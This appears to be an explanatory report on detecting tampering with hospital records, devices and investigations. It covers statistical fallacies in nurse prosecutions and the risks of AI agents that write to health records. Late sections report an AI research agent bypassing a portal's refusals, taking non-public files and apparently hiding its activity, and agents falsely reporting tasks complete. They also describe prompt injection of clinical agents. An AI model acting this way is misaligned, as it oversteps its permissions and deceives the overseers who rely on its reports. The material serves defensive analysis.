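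Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared each trust with its own past and with other trusts. Hospitals looking for tampering would need both comparisons. If a harmful change reached every hospital in the same software upgrade, their death rates would rise together and none would stand out from the rest, but each would look worse than its own past. If the tampering began before the records did, a hospital's past would already include its effects, and only the comparison with other hospitals could reveal them.

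Mid Staffordshire, a trust in central England, repeatedly blamed clinical coding for mortality alarms that proved correct. Its stroke deaths crossed the first warning limit in the third quarter of 2007, and there were also signals for other conditions from the middle of that year. The regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess mortality and many organisational failures. The case did not involve tampering, but coding would be just as tempting an explanation if it had, because it is so often the correct one.

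### When the hospital cannot trust its own logs

Outcome monitoring is most useful for detecting tampering when the usual records agree only because the same fault or person has affected them all. For example, if altered pump software changed the dose and falsified the log, a rise in bleeding among patients on that pump model could still reveal a problem. The rise would give investigators a drug, a device and an approximate date, though not a cause, so they could weigh infusion bags and test pumps where a discrepancy was most likely.

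The expected number of events also needs protection, because the risk model calculates it from diagnoses in the patient's record. Cecil and colleagues report that most trusts appeared to have changed some of their submitted data after alerts about heart attacks and blood poisoning. The changes raised the relative risk of death by only 1% to 5%, and there is no suggestion that they were dishonest. Still, a hospital that suspects tampering should calculate the expected risk from a copy of the data made before the alarm and, where it can, use outcomes recorded outside the EHR, such as registered deaths.

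General mortality figures are too slow and broad to detect subtle tampering. England's main indicator combines all of a trust's patients and covers deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Its publisher warns in *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) that the indicator doesn't measure quality of care, and that the gap between observed and expected deaths is not a count of avoidable ones. The indicator also runs about five months behind. In July 2026 the board of Oxford University Hospitals received a figure for the year to December 2025 (Carruthers and Armitage, *Learning From Deaths Report*, 2026).

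The Oxford trust also reviews every death individually, and finished 99% of its reviews within eight weeks in the first quarter of 2026. One review led the trust to tighten its procedure for replacing one drug with another across the hospital, including prompt updates to order templates and warnings in the EHR. Such a review can find a problem from a single death, without the series of deaths that a CUSUM needs.

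The consultant responsible for the patient reviews the death first, which would be little protection if that consultant were the suspect. Other consultants re-examine at least a quarter of the deaths, chosen at random. A medical examiner, who is an independent doctor, also scrutinises each death and gives the family a chance to raise concerns. Since 9 September 2024, the law has required this for all deaths in England that don't go to a coroner, including those of family doctors' patients. Relatives may know what the patient was like that morning and who visited, and their account doesn't come from the chart.

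## How can tampering be told from error, malfunction and chance?

A rise in deaths or a mismatch between two records is a reason to investigate, but either can result from bad luck, a mistake, a faulty device or a deliberate act. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report commissioned by a section of the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) separate the question of whether anybody did wrong from the question of whether the suspect did it. People tend to merge the two when they suspect someone. In most murder cases, the police know there was a crime and have to find out who committed it, but when hospital patients die, investigators may not know whether there was a crime. A nurse's presence at many of the deaths can't by itself answer either question, though it may seem to answer both.

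### A coincidence that happens to one nurse in 10,000

Suppose a nurse has been on duty for so many deaths that only one innocent nurse in 10,000 would experience as many by chance. In a country with 300,000 nurses, about 30 innocent ones would have such a record. If one nurse in the country is killing patients and has the same record, then a nurse with that record has, on this evidence alone, about a 30 in 31 chance of being innocent, not 1 in 10,000.

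The prosecutor's fallacy confuses P(data | innocence), the probability of the observed deaths if a nurse is innocent, with P(innocence | data), the probability that the nurse is innocent given those deaths. The mistake is easy to make in court because experts often report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work. At the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, a nurse in Maryland, an epidemiologist put the probability that so many of her patients would have cardiac arrests by chance at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted Bolding because the figures showed that she was present but did not link her to a criminal act.

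Bayes' rule gives the correct calculation. In terms of odds, it is

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | guilt) / P(evidence | innocence).

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a guilty nurse would have the unusual record, divided by the probability that an innocent nurse would. If one nurse in 300,000 is guilty, a guilty nurse is certain to have the record, and an innocent nurse has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having it, the ratio is 10,000. The record then raises the odds of guilt from about 1:300,000 to about 1:30.

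Now suppose that the EHR's version history shows that somebody using this nurse's account rewrote a patient's blood pressure after the patient had collapsed. If half of guilty nurses would leave such an entry, but only one innocent nurse in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 500. These invented figures give the following results:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the latest evidence | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
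|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 300,000 | 0.0003% |
| Unusual number of deaths | 10,000 | 1 to 30 | 3% |
| Deaths and an altered entry, rare among innocent nurses | 500 | 17 to 1 | 94% |
| Deaths and an altered entry, found for 1 innocent nurse in 20 | 10 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Deaths, but no altered entry after a full search | 0.5 | 1 to 60 | 1.6% |

The altered entry alone would leave the odds at 1 to 600, so in this example neither piece of evidence is persuasive without the other. The result also depends heavily on how often innocent nurses make similar changes. Investigators should measure this rate by searching the entries of colleagues who are not under suspicion before calling an entry incriminating.

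As with successive checks on an order, this works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If one software fault caused both the overdoses and the odd entries, the second ratio would be much smaller than 500.

Green and colleagues put the odds that any given health worker is a serial killer at about one in millions before considering any evidence. They accept that a cluster of deaths can be strong evidence when combined with other evidence, such as the wills and medical records that Shipman falsified. They add that finding nothing to support the suspicion in a careful investigation may be a strong sign that the cluster has another cause.

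### Deciding which deaths count

The figure of one in 10,000 also depends on investigators counting the deaths fairly. They usually leave out deaths with an obvious natural cause and count those they judge "suspicious". If they already have a suspect, they may be quicker to label deaths on that person's shifts suspicious without realising it.

Green and colleagues use an imaginary ward to show how knowing about a suspicion can bias reviewers. Deaths on the ward double from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse, who has done nothing wrong. Reviewers with no suspect in mind would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in both years, or 10 before the nurse arrived and 20 after. If reviewers who know about the suspicion instead call 5% of the earlier deaths and 15% of the later ones suspicious, the counts become 5 and 30. Suspicious deaths then seem to have risen sixfold,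 and the p-value for the change in their share of all deaths is 0.0068.

In another of their examples, 16 suspicious deaths occur over 45 shifts, 9 of them in the mornings. The nurse works 15 of the shifts, including most of the mornings:

| Review | Deaths on the nurse's 15 shifts | Deaths on the other 30 shifts | p-value, ignoring time of day | p-value, allowing for time of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
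| Even-handed | 10 | 6 | 0.017 | 0.378 |
| Slightly biased | 12 | 4 | 0.0007 | 0.031 |

Scientists conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. In the even-handed review, the evidence against the nurse disappears once the statistician allows for the higher death rate in the mornings. In the biased review, reviewers have added two deaths to the nurse's shifts and removed two from other shifts, and the result stays significant after the same correction.

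Experimental evidence suggests that background information can influence experts' judgments. In a study by Dror and colleagues, forensic pathologists judged the same autopsy findings from a child's death. They were more likely to call it homicide if told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if told that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Some pathologists replied that such details are relevant to their work. Green and colleagues answer that in a trial, the court should weigh those details, not the pathologist. If a pathologist calls a death suspicious because a suspected nurse was on duty, and the court then treats the nurse's presence as further evidence, the court counts the same fact twice.

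### Two nurses convicted and later acquitted

A Dutch court convicted the paediatric nurse Lucia de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders in 2003, and an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven in 2004. Colleagues had already been gossiping about her for months when a child in her care died suddenly. Hospital officials then looked for other suspicious events on her shifts and found eight. Investigators found more at two hospitals where she had worked before.

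A criminologist told the court that the probability of so many events occurring on de Berk's shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million. He had multiplied the p-values from the three hospitals, which is an error because the product shrinks with every hospital added. A nurse with an average p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 hospitals would get a result of about one in a million. Statisticians who reanalysed the data found that the probability might have been as high as one in 25.

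There were also ordinary explanations for the deaths linked to de Berk. Managers had moved babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward at about the time she qualified for harder tasks. Green and colleagues add that a conscientious nurse checks patients more often, arrives early and leaves late, and so discovers more of the deaths. When the judges asked de Berk why so many of her patients had died, she could not tell them. Independent experts found several possible reasons only after the conviction, and a court acquitted her in 2010. A nurse accused over a pump's output would also be unable to explain it, since nurses rarely know how a pump's software works.

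An Italian court sentenced the nurse Daniela Poggiali to life imprisonment after a pathologist found more potassium than expected in a dead patient's eye fluid. The prosecution took this as a sign that she had injected potassium chloride. Potassium in the eye rises after any death, so the pathologist had predicted a normal level from the time since death. Green and colleagues explain that this prediction came from a sample of people unlike the patient and had no margin of error. A correct analysis put the measured level within the normal range of variation, and a later court acquitted Poggiali.

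### The disputed Letby convictions

Lucy Letby, a former neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. A jury convicted her in 2023, and a second jury convicted her of one further count of attempted murder in 2024.

In July 2024 the Royal Statistical Society acknowledged concerns among its members and other statisticians in its *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case*, without taking a position on the verdicts. Much of the criticism is about a chart shown to the jury that marked Letby as on duty at every event in the charges. If reviewers judge events suspicious partly because a certain nurse was there, that nurse will naturally appear at every event judged suspicious. Whether that happened in this case is disputed.

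Letby's prosecutors relied on medical experts' opinions about why each baby collapsed, blood tests that they said showed insulin poisoning, notes in her handwriting and nursing records that they alleged she had falsified. Unlike de Berk's prosecutors, they did not rest their case on a calculated probability. The medical evidence is now also in dispute. An international panel of doctors working on Letby's behalf attributes the collapses to poor care and natural causes, according to Sky News' *Decision not to charge Lucy Letby over alleged harm to more babies* (2026). If the panel is right, there were no murders, and it hardly matters who was on duty.

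The Court of Appeal (2024) refused Letby permission to challenge her convictions. Her preliminary application to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send cases back to the courts, dates from 3 February 2025 (*Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review*). In July 2026 the commission directed the Metropolitan Police to make enquiries into one aspect of the original investigation, and the force opened a formal investigation in August. Officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence (Hits Radio, *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*). In November, Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review over alleged failures to disclose information about a prosecution expert (IBTimes UK, *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness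 Disclosure Concerns*, 2026). The convictions still stood in early December 2026.

### Faults that look like somebody's doing

Some clusters of deaths have a cause that neither the suspect nor the investigators would think of. A nurse in Toronto came under suspicion over a series of baby deaths before scientists realised that new latex parts in feeding tubes and bottles might be responsible. A statistician worked out when deaths had begun to rise on an English neonatal ward, and a doctor recognised the date as the day the hospital changed its milk formula supplier.

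A faulty infusion set, the tubing that carries the drug from the bag through the pump to the patient, can look much like altered pump software. If the set lets too much fluid through, the pump may still record the programmed amount. This could explain the earlier example, where a bag held 12 mL less than the log implied. Infusion sets for BD's Alaris pumps were recalled in 2026, and the FDA said that users might not recognise the deviations. A technician who tested the pump with new tubing might find nothing wrong, so the hospital needs to keep the original set.

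One way to separate these explanations is to compare where the problem occurs across wards, staff and devices. A bad batch of tubing should cause trouble on every ward that uses it, whoever is on duty. A person's mistakes or deliberate acts should recur on the different devices that person uses. Altered software would cause problems in the pump model that runs it, just as an ordinary software fault does.

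Doctors in Liverpool used this kind of comparison in the 1990s, after five children with cystic fibrosis developed a rare bowel obstruction at one hospital. Researchers compared 14 patients who had the condition with 56 who did not. Treatment in Liverpool was associated with about twice the risk, which might have suggested poor care or deliberate harm, but the association was no longer significant after they adjusted for the use of high-strength enzyme capsules. All five children had started taking these capsules 12 to 15 months before they fell ill.

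Britain's Post Office did not look for a common cause of the shortfalls in its branches' accounts. From 1999 the branches used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system, which sometimes reported that money was missing when it wasn't. Over the following years, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud or false accounting. For most of that time, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not. The sub-postmasters had little chance of producing any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

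In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff had been able to change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Parliament quashed most of the sub-postmasters' remaining convictions in 2024 through a special law.

Prosecutors had treated P(shortfall | honesty), the probability that an honest person would show a shortfall, as almost zero, when a faulty system made it much higher. A hospital would repeat the mistake if it disciplined a nurse on the basis of an EHR entry without checking whether the software had known faults or whether anyone else could have changed the data. The supplier may be the only party with this information and has an interest in what the check finds, so the nurse's representatives need access to the information too.

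### Was the change deliberate?

Whether a change was tampering also depends on what the person who made it intended, which is a separate question from the two that Green and colleagues distinguish. A log can't establish intent, as the dispute over the Houston transplant criteria shows.

Investigators can test for intent by comparing how likely the errors would be under each explanation. Suppose ten of a physician's dose entries are wrong, and all ten are too high. Careless typing would presumably produce high and low errors equally often, so the probability that all ten would be too high is about 1 in 1,000. Someone trying to give patients too much would produce only high errors. If the odds of tampering versus careless typing were 1 to 1,000 before this evidence, they are now about even.

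But a faulty order template that fills in too high a dose would also produce ten high entries. If such a fault was ten times as likely as tampering before the entries were examined, it is still ten times as likely afterwards, because both explanations predict the entries equally well. The pattern makes carelessness less plausible but doesn't help distinguish tampering from malfunction. The next step is to check the doses of colleagues who used the same template. If those are also too high, the template is probably the cause.

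Concealment is usually better evidence of intent than the error itself, because a faulty template can cause an error without anyone intending it. But people also conceal honest mistakes when they fear punishment. A nurse who backdates an entry to cover up a late dose has tampered with the record, but this doesn't show that the nurse meant to harm the patient.

### What an investigation should do

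To protect the patient, staff should check them and replace a suspect pump without waiting to learn what went wrong. The same applies when staff suspect a colleague. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined the events at Letby's hospital, published its report in September 2026. Its *Recommendations* call for a one-page national protocol under which managers must act immediately on any suspicion of deliberate harm raised in good faith, even if they don't believe it and the person raising it isn't sure. One of the first measures is likely to be moving the suspected person away from patients. Managers may decline to act only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that judgement.

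This is compatible with the warnings about coincidence, because protecting patients requires much less certainty than blaming someone. If the odds of guilt are 1 to 30, the nurse in the earlier example is very probably innocent, but a 3% chance that the nurse is killing patients is far too high to ignore. The hospital can move the nurse to other work for a few weeks and make clear that this is not a finding of guilt.

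The hospital should keep the logs, the pump, the tubing, the bag and any blood samples, and record who handles them. Nobody should reset the pump, update it or return it to use until a specialist has copied its data. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) gives investigators general advice to first collect the data most likely to disappear, work from copies, and use hashes to show that the copies match the originals. The hospital also has to stop automatic deletion, including at its suppliers. The Thirlwall Inquiry wants cameras at insulin stores to keep recordings for at least 28 days, but that minimum would be too short for a suspicion that takes months to form.

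If the EHR is in doubt, investigators should turn to evidence outside it, such as stock counts, laboratory samples, door records and the supplier's own copies. The inquiry recommends electronic locks that record who opens an insulin store, and mandatory national rules for how laboratories test and report insulin results. Both would create evidence outside the nursing notes. It also recommends harmonising computer systems across the health service by December 2028 so that staff need to enter a baby's data only once. This would save time and prevent copying errors, but hospitals would lose a chance to compare separate entries, so they should keep the original device and laboratory data.

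Green and colleagues recommend that a lead investigator who knows the whole case should give each expert only what the task requires. A toxicologist needs to know the circumstances in which staff collected the sample, but not whether the suspect had access to the patient. Doctors who decide which deaths are suspicious should record their conclusions before they learn who was on duty. Mixing in charts from other shifts would also help, because the reviewers couldn't then assume that every case is connected to a suspect. An engineer could likewise test the suspect pump among several others without knowing which one it is.

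The experts should be independent of both the suspect and the hospital. Managers know the ward best, but if deaths rose after they cut staffing, they may find it easier to believe that one employee is to blame. Where blinding isn't practical, Green and colleagues want investigators to explain why in court.

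## What changes when AI agents can write to clinical systems?

An investigator who finds a wrong dose in a chart can ask the person named in the audit trail what happened. If an AI agent made the entry, that person may not know. The agent may have been following instructions that somebody else wrote, and it may not repeat the entry when given the same task. How much this matters to a hospital depends on what it allows its agents to do.

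### What agents may do in late 2026

An agent that only reads charts can't alter them. If an agent drafts notes or orders, a clinician has to accept each draft before it takes effect. Charting adds observations to the record, and ordering starts or changes a treatment.

In September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals, to the EHR made by Epic, the largest US supplier. Clinicians can ask about recent medication changes, laboratory results or unresolved problems, and ChatGPT can point to the evidence in the chart, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). The connection is read-only. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* states that the connection can't update records, place orders or message patients, and that clinicians remain responsible for checking the record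 and deciding on care.

A wrong answer can still lead a clinician to enter a wrong order. In an evaluation that OpenAI organised, physicians rated 99.1% of the program's answers as safe. The share was lowest for reviews of medication history and safety, at 97.9% of 284 tasks, which leaves about six answers not rated safe.

Epic pointed out that the connection uses freely available FHIR interfaces. Because FHIR also allows writing, only the agent's permissions keep it from changing a chart.

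Art, Epic's assistant for clinicians, drafts visit notes and can queue orders for the clinician to review and sign. Epic may go further. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that the company was looking into agents that could help health systems reduce appointment delays.

*Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an agent that went on sale to US hospitals in September. A nurse dictates vital signs, fluid measurements and assessments at the bedside, and the agent enters them into separate fields of the chart. Mistakes in these fields can spread further than mistakes in a written note because other software reads the fields directly. If the agent records a weight in pounds as kilograms, decision support may approve a dose meant for a patient about twice as heavy.

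*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) documents honest mistakes of this kind by Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to a visit and turns the conversation into structured updates to the chart. Several of the researchers work for its supplier, Canvas Medical. Over three months of live use, clinicians gave feedback 107 times, and eight of their comments concerned statements that the agent had attributed to the wrong speaker. In one case, a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems and the agent charted them as hers. Clinicians who reviewed test cases also found that it sometimes recorded a doctor's personal anecdote as the patient's history.

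Outside special pilots, a medication order in the United States still needs a licensed prescriber's authority, even if software drafted it. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that allowed software from the company Doctronic to renew certain prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one, after doctors had reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The pilot excluded drugs for pain and ADHD. Renewal is a cautious place to start because a simple comparison will show whether the new dose differs from the last one that a human prescribed.

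For other kinds of orders, the evidence still comes mostly from simulations. Fan and colleagues found that researchers usually measured whether an agent completed its task. They checked less consistently how reliably it worked or whether anyone could trace the evidence behind its actions, which an investigator would need to know.

### Whose name is on the entry?

Many hospitals let agents work under a clinician's login, according to *The Agentic AI Trust Gap*, a 2026 report by the access-control company Imprivata. For the report, the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Imprivata sells a product that manages the identities of AI agents, so it benefits if hospitals find the results alarming.

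*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports results from an Imprivata survey of organisations using AI agents. In clinical work, 35% ran agents under a clinician's delegated identity, 16% used only service accounts, which belong to software, and 46% used a mixture of the two. Brinsa notes that Imprivata published no response rate, fieldwork dates or questionnaire. The answers also cover agents that arrange appointments or discharges, so they don't show how many agents can change a dose.

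In the survey's most quoted result, 72% of organisations said they deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". This does not mean that 72% of agents are unapproved. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 28% of the organisations already used agents regularly and 44% were testing them. Among organisations with a chief AI officer, 73% reported unapproved deployments, compared with 44% of those where the head of information security was in charge. AI officers may be more permissive, or they may know about more deployments.

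Suppose an infusion rate is raised from 10 to 12 units an hour through Physician A's account. The physician may have typed the 12, asked an agent to enter it, approved an agent's suggestion, or known nothing about the change. If the agent shares the physician's login, the audit trail may contain the same entry in all four cases. The physician is then in a similar position to the British sub-postmasters, who had to answer for changes that other people could make to their accounts without their knowledge.

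A shared login also weakens software that looks for unusual behaviour. In an invented example, a physician opens about 40 charts a day, with a standard deviation of 8. A day with 20 extra charts is 2.5 standard deviations above the average and might prompt a question. Now an agent under the same login opens about 200 more charts a day, with a standard deviation of 50. The combined standard deviation is

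√(8² + 50²) ≈ 51,

so the same 20 extra charts are only 0.4 standard deviations above the new average. If the agent had its own account, the physician's figures would be as informative as before, and the hospital could learn separately what is normal for the agent.

### Orders that change from run to run

An agent's normal behavior may be hard to define because a language model can respond differently each time it gets the same request. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this variation affects orders. They used MedAgentBench, a set of 300 clinical tasks in which an agent reads a simulated FHIR record and sends requests to change it. For example, the agent may have to order a test if the last result is too old.

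The researchers chose 50 tasks that can involve a change to the record and ran each five times with identical inputs. They tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. That made 1,000 runs in total. A task that never leads to an order can't produce conflicting orders, so the comparison covers only tasks in which the agent ordered something at least once:

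| | Qwen, low temperature | Qwen, higher temperature | Llama, low temperature | Llama, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order made in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average chance that two runs disagreed | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
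| Benchmark's pass or fail changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

Here an "order" means any request to change the record, including one that only adds an observation. Many of the differences were mechanical. In some runs the agent sent the order to an address that the record server would have rejected, and in others it garbled the request and then repeated the mistake. But in 28 of the 43 tasks in the last column, the runs differed in clinical content. Most of these differences were in a recorded value or the code for a test or procedure. Five involved the medication and three involved the dose.

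Missing orders would be easy to overlook. Across the 26 tasks where Llama placed an order in only some runs, it placed none in 72 runs and declared itself finished in 61 of those. Some of these tasks may not have needed an order, but a hospital still can't rely on an agent's report that a task is complete and should compare it with the orders that reached the EHR. The benchmark makes this problem worse because it sends the agent a success message even when a real server would have refused the order.

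These rates don't apply to the agents that hospitals are buying. Both models were small and compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and they passed only 18% to 31% of the runs. The study shows that weak agents fail inconsistently. No task passed in all five runs while the substance of its orders changed, so the study gives no evidence that good agents' successful orders vary. As Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge, a leading model might show none of this inconsistency. A later version of the benchmark's software also no longer requires the agent to write requests by hand, a step that caused many of the failures.

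The study's method is useful even if its rates are not. Before buying an agent, a hospital could give it the same fictitious patient fifty times and count how often the order changes. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether an odd dose from the agent is suspicious. The hospital would also have to repeat the test after every update. In Canvas Medical's tests of successive versions of Hyperscribe, the median quality score rose from about 83% to 95% as soon as the company switched to newer language models. Software that had learned the old version's usual behaviour might have flagged this improvement as a change in behaviour.

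### When the text misleads the agent

An agent reads referral letters, patient messages, old notes and web pages, so anyone who can add text to these sources can influence what it does. The text may include false information, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have, or instructions to the agent. Language models receive both instructions and data as text, so a model may obey a sentence in a document it was only supposed to summarise. Security specialists call this prompt injection. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experts' concern that an outsider could take over an agent this way while it works under a physician's supervision.

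Published clinical tests suggest that models too readily accept false details and are susceptible to planted instructions. In 2025 Omar and colleagues gave six language models 300 invented patient cases, each with one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. The models treated the detail as real and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model and settings. A cautionary instruction reduced the average from 66% to 44%. In another 2025 test, Clusmann and colleagues planted instructions in the material given to four commercial models that interpret medical images, and all four were susceptible.

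Those models are now old, and none of them could write to a record. In more recent work, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Klang and colleagues found that clinical agents acted without noticing errors in patients' identities. If an agent proceeds with the wrong patient's chart, an ordinary filing mistake can lead to a wrong order.

Misleading input is difficult to detect afterwards because the EHR may accurately record that an authorised agent read a document and drafted an order consistent with it, and that a physician signed the order. Practice Fusion's paid alerts likewise misled doctors before they wrote the order. The agent may also copy the false detail into its own note. The next clinician or agent then sees it in the hospital's chart, where it looks more reliable than it did in a letter from an unknown sender.

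An investigator tracing such a detail needs the document exactly as the agent saw it. The current version may differ because a web page has changed or a colleague has corrected the letter.

### A mistake, a deception or a harmful act?

When an agent enters a wrong dose, the hospital has to find out whether the agent made a mistake, somebody misled it, or it acted harmfully on its own. A mistake needs a software correction. If somebody misled the agent, that person has tampered with the record even though the agent made the entry, and other patients' documents may contain the same misleading content. If the agent acted harmfully on its own, the hospital has to stop it from writing to any system until the supplier can explain why it did so.

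Saved inputs allow a test that is impossible with a human suspect, which is to repeat the decision. Suppose that the agent drafted 12 units an hour where 10 was right. The investigator runs the same version of the agent on the same inputs 50 times in a test system, without real patients:

| Result of the reruns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 12 in about half of the runs | The agent is unreliable on this task |
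| 12 in nearly every run, but never once a certain letter is removed | The letter led to the wrong dose |
| 10 in every run | Something differed on the day, or the draft was a rare event |

In the last case, the true chance of a 12 is probably below 6%, because an event with a 6% chance would be absent from all 50 runs less than 5% of the time. The investigator should then check whether the saved inputs are complete, whether the supplier changed the model, and whether somebody edited the draft after the agent produced it.

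Rerunning an agent may not reproduce what it originally wrote. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at a temperature of zero, their models gave identical answers when the computer handled one request at a time, but not always when it handled others at the same time. A hospital should therefore save what the agent wrote as well as what it read. If a letter turns out to be the cause, a person still has to find out whether its author lied or made a mistake.

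The least documented possibility in healthcare is that an agent does harm without an outsider prompting it. In a non-clinical test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project. Brinsa describes an incident in Australia that came closer to health data. An OpenAI research agent was studying public spending on medicines when a government statistics portal repeatedly rejected its requests. The agent found another way in, retrieved non-public files and wrote records to an internal server. Nobody had told it to break in, and officials said it did not appear to have taken personal data. Bettelheim adds that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, thought the agent had tried to hide its activity.

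Neither case involved a patient's treatment, and a hospital's agent has a narrower task and fewer tools than a research agent. But the Australian agent's task sounded harmless too. Hospitals should not assume that an agent will stay within its instructions just because nobody has a reason to misuse it.

A change that goes beyond the agent's permissions is unauthorised whatever led to it, so the hospital can act on it without investigators having to decide whether software can have intentions. A harmful change within the agent's permissions is harder to classify. Repeated errors in one direction, or false statements in the agent's account of what it did, would suggest more than an ordinary mistake, but a badly designed model could produce both.

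### What to record and what to permit

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry group that works with the government on security, recommends treating agents as a new category of insider. Its guidance, as summarised by Imprivata (2026), calls for limiting agents' EHR access and setting baselines for their normal behaviour. Imprivata's guide to the council's advice also recommends giving each agent a unique identity with documented capabilities and limits.

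Hospitals disagree about how much has to change. In Imprivata's survey, only 17% of leaders thought their existing identity systems were sufficient without adaptation, while nearly half thought they were mostly sufficient but needed adapting (Pennic, 2026, *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*). In a separate survey, nearly half said their organisations already registered and authorised AI identities separately from human ones (TechTarget, *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*). Doing so takes little work compared with reconstructing months of mixed human and AI activity afterwards.

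A separate account for the AI agent shows that the agent made a change, but not who requested or approved it. The FHIR standard can record both. Its security event record, AuditEvent, can list several participants and mark which of them made the request. Its data origin record, Provenance, can name the software that produced the data, the person it acted for, and the sources it used. The field for that person is optional, so a hospital has to insist that its suppliers fill it in.

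For the change from 10 to 12, a useful set of entries would contain the following invented details:

| Field | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Acting software | Infusion agent, version 4.2 | Find everything this version did |
| On behalf of | Physician A | Find the responsible person |
| Request | "Update the infusion for the new weight" | Compare the task with the action |
| Inputs | Saved copies of two notes and one result | Repeat the decision |
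| Draft | 12 units an hour, 14:03:10 | See what the agent proposed |
| Approved order | 12 units an hour, 14:05:25 | See whether the physician changed it |
| Approved by | Physician A, with a second proof of identity | Separate approval from drafting |

The agent should not be able to edit these entries, so they belong in a tamper-evident log outside its control. The saved inputs contain patient data and need the same protection and retention period as the chart. Storing every document in full for every action could be expensive, so where the EHR already keeps old versions, the log can store a link and a hash, and save full copies only of material from outside the EHR.

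Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do, while records only help explain the damage afterwards. An agent that summarises charts needs no write access. One that prepares infusion orders might be allowed only to read a single patient's chart and draft a change to an existing order. Hyperscribe partly follows this principle, because it can act only through a fixed set of commands. A hospital can test such a limit by asking the agent to exceed it, which is easier than testing the agent's judgement.

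An agent's access should also end when its task does. In 2024 an automated note-taker joined a meeting at an Ontario hospital through the calendar of a doctor who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. This breached patients' confidentiality but didn't change their charts. An agent with write access that no one remembered to revoke could do more harm. Sean Kelly, a physician and Imprivata executive, suggests giving an agent credentials that cover one task and expire after a set time.

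If an agent drafts orders before committing them, a clinician has a chance to catch a bad one before it reaches the patient. Hospitals should also be able to reverse an agent's changes, for example by restoring every field that version 4.2 of the agent has altered since Monday. This requires the system to keep old values and to give the agent its own account, so that the hospital doesn't undo a physician's work as well. Restoring the record does not undo a dose that has already been given. An agent can reasonably tidy duplicate entries on its own if the originals remain available, but a change to a running infusion needs approval first. Even clerical actions may cause harm, as in Brinsa's example of an agent that moves an appointment without accounting for why it was urgent.

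### Is a clinician's signature enough?

Some people would say these precautions add little as long as a clinician signs every order. The clinician knows the patient, can compare the draft with what they see at the bedside, and is legally responsible for the result. Hospitals already rely on senior doctors to check trainees' work and on prescribers to check what an order template fills in. After the signature, the order still goes through the pharmacist, the pump limits and the nurse, whether a person or an agent wrote it. On this view, an agent that can only draft orders is no more dangerous than a template that is sometimes wrong.

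An agent good enough to be useful is seldom wrong, so the people reviewing its work get into the habit of approving it. If a physician approves 40 drafts a day and one in 500 contains a dangerous error, the physician will meet one about every twelve working days, after approving nearly 500 good drafts in a row. Few people read the 500th draft as carefully as the first. Nurses who accept a pump's automatic settings and prescribers who dismiss interaction alerts form the same habit, because they are usually right to click through.

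How much a signature is worth depends on how often the clinician refuses a wrong draft. In another invented example, one draft in 100 is wrong, and two physicians both approve 99% of the correct ones:

| Physician | Wrong drafts approved | Share of approved orders that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 0.2% |
| Hurried | 90% | 0.9% |

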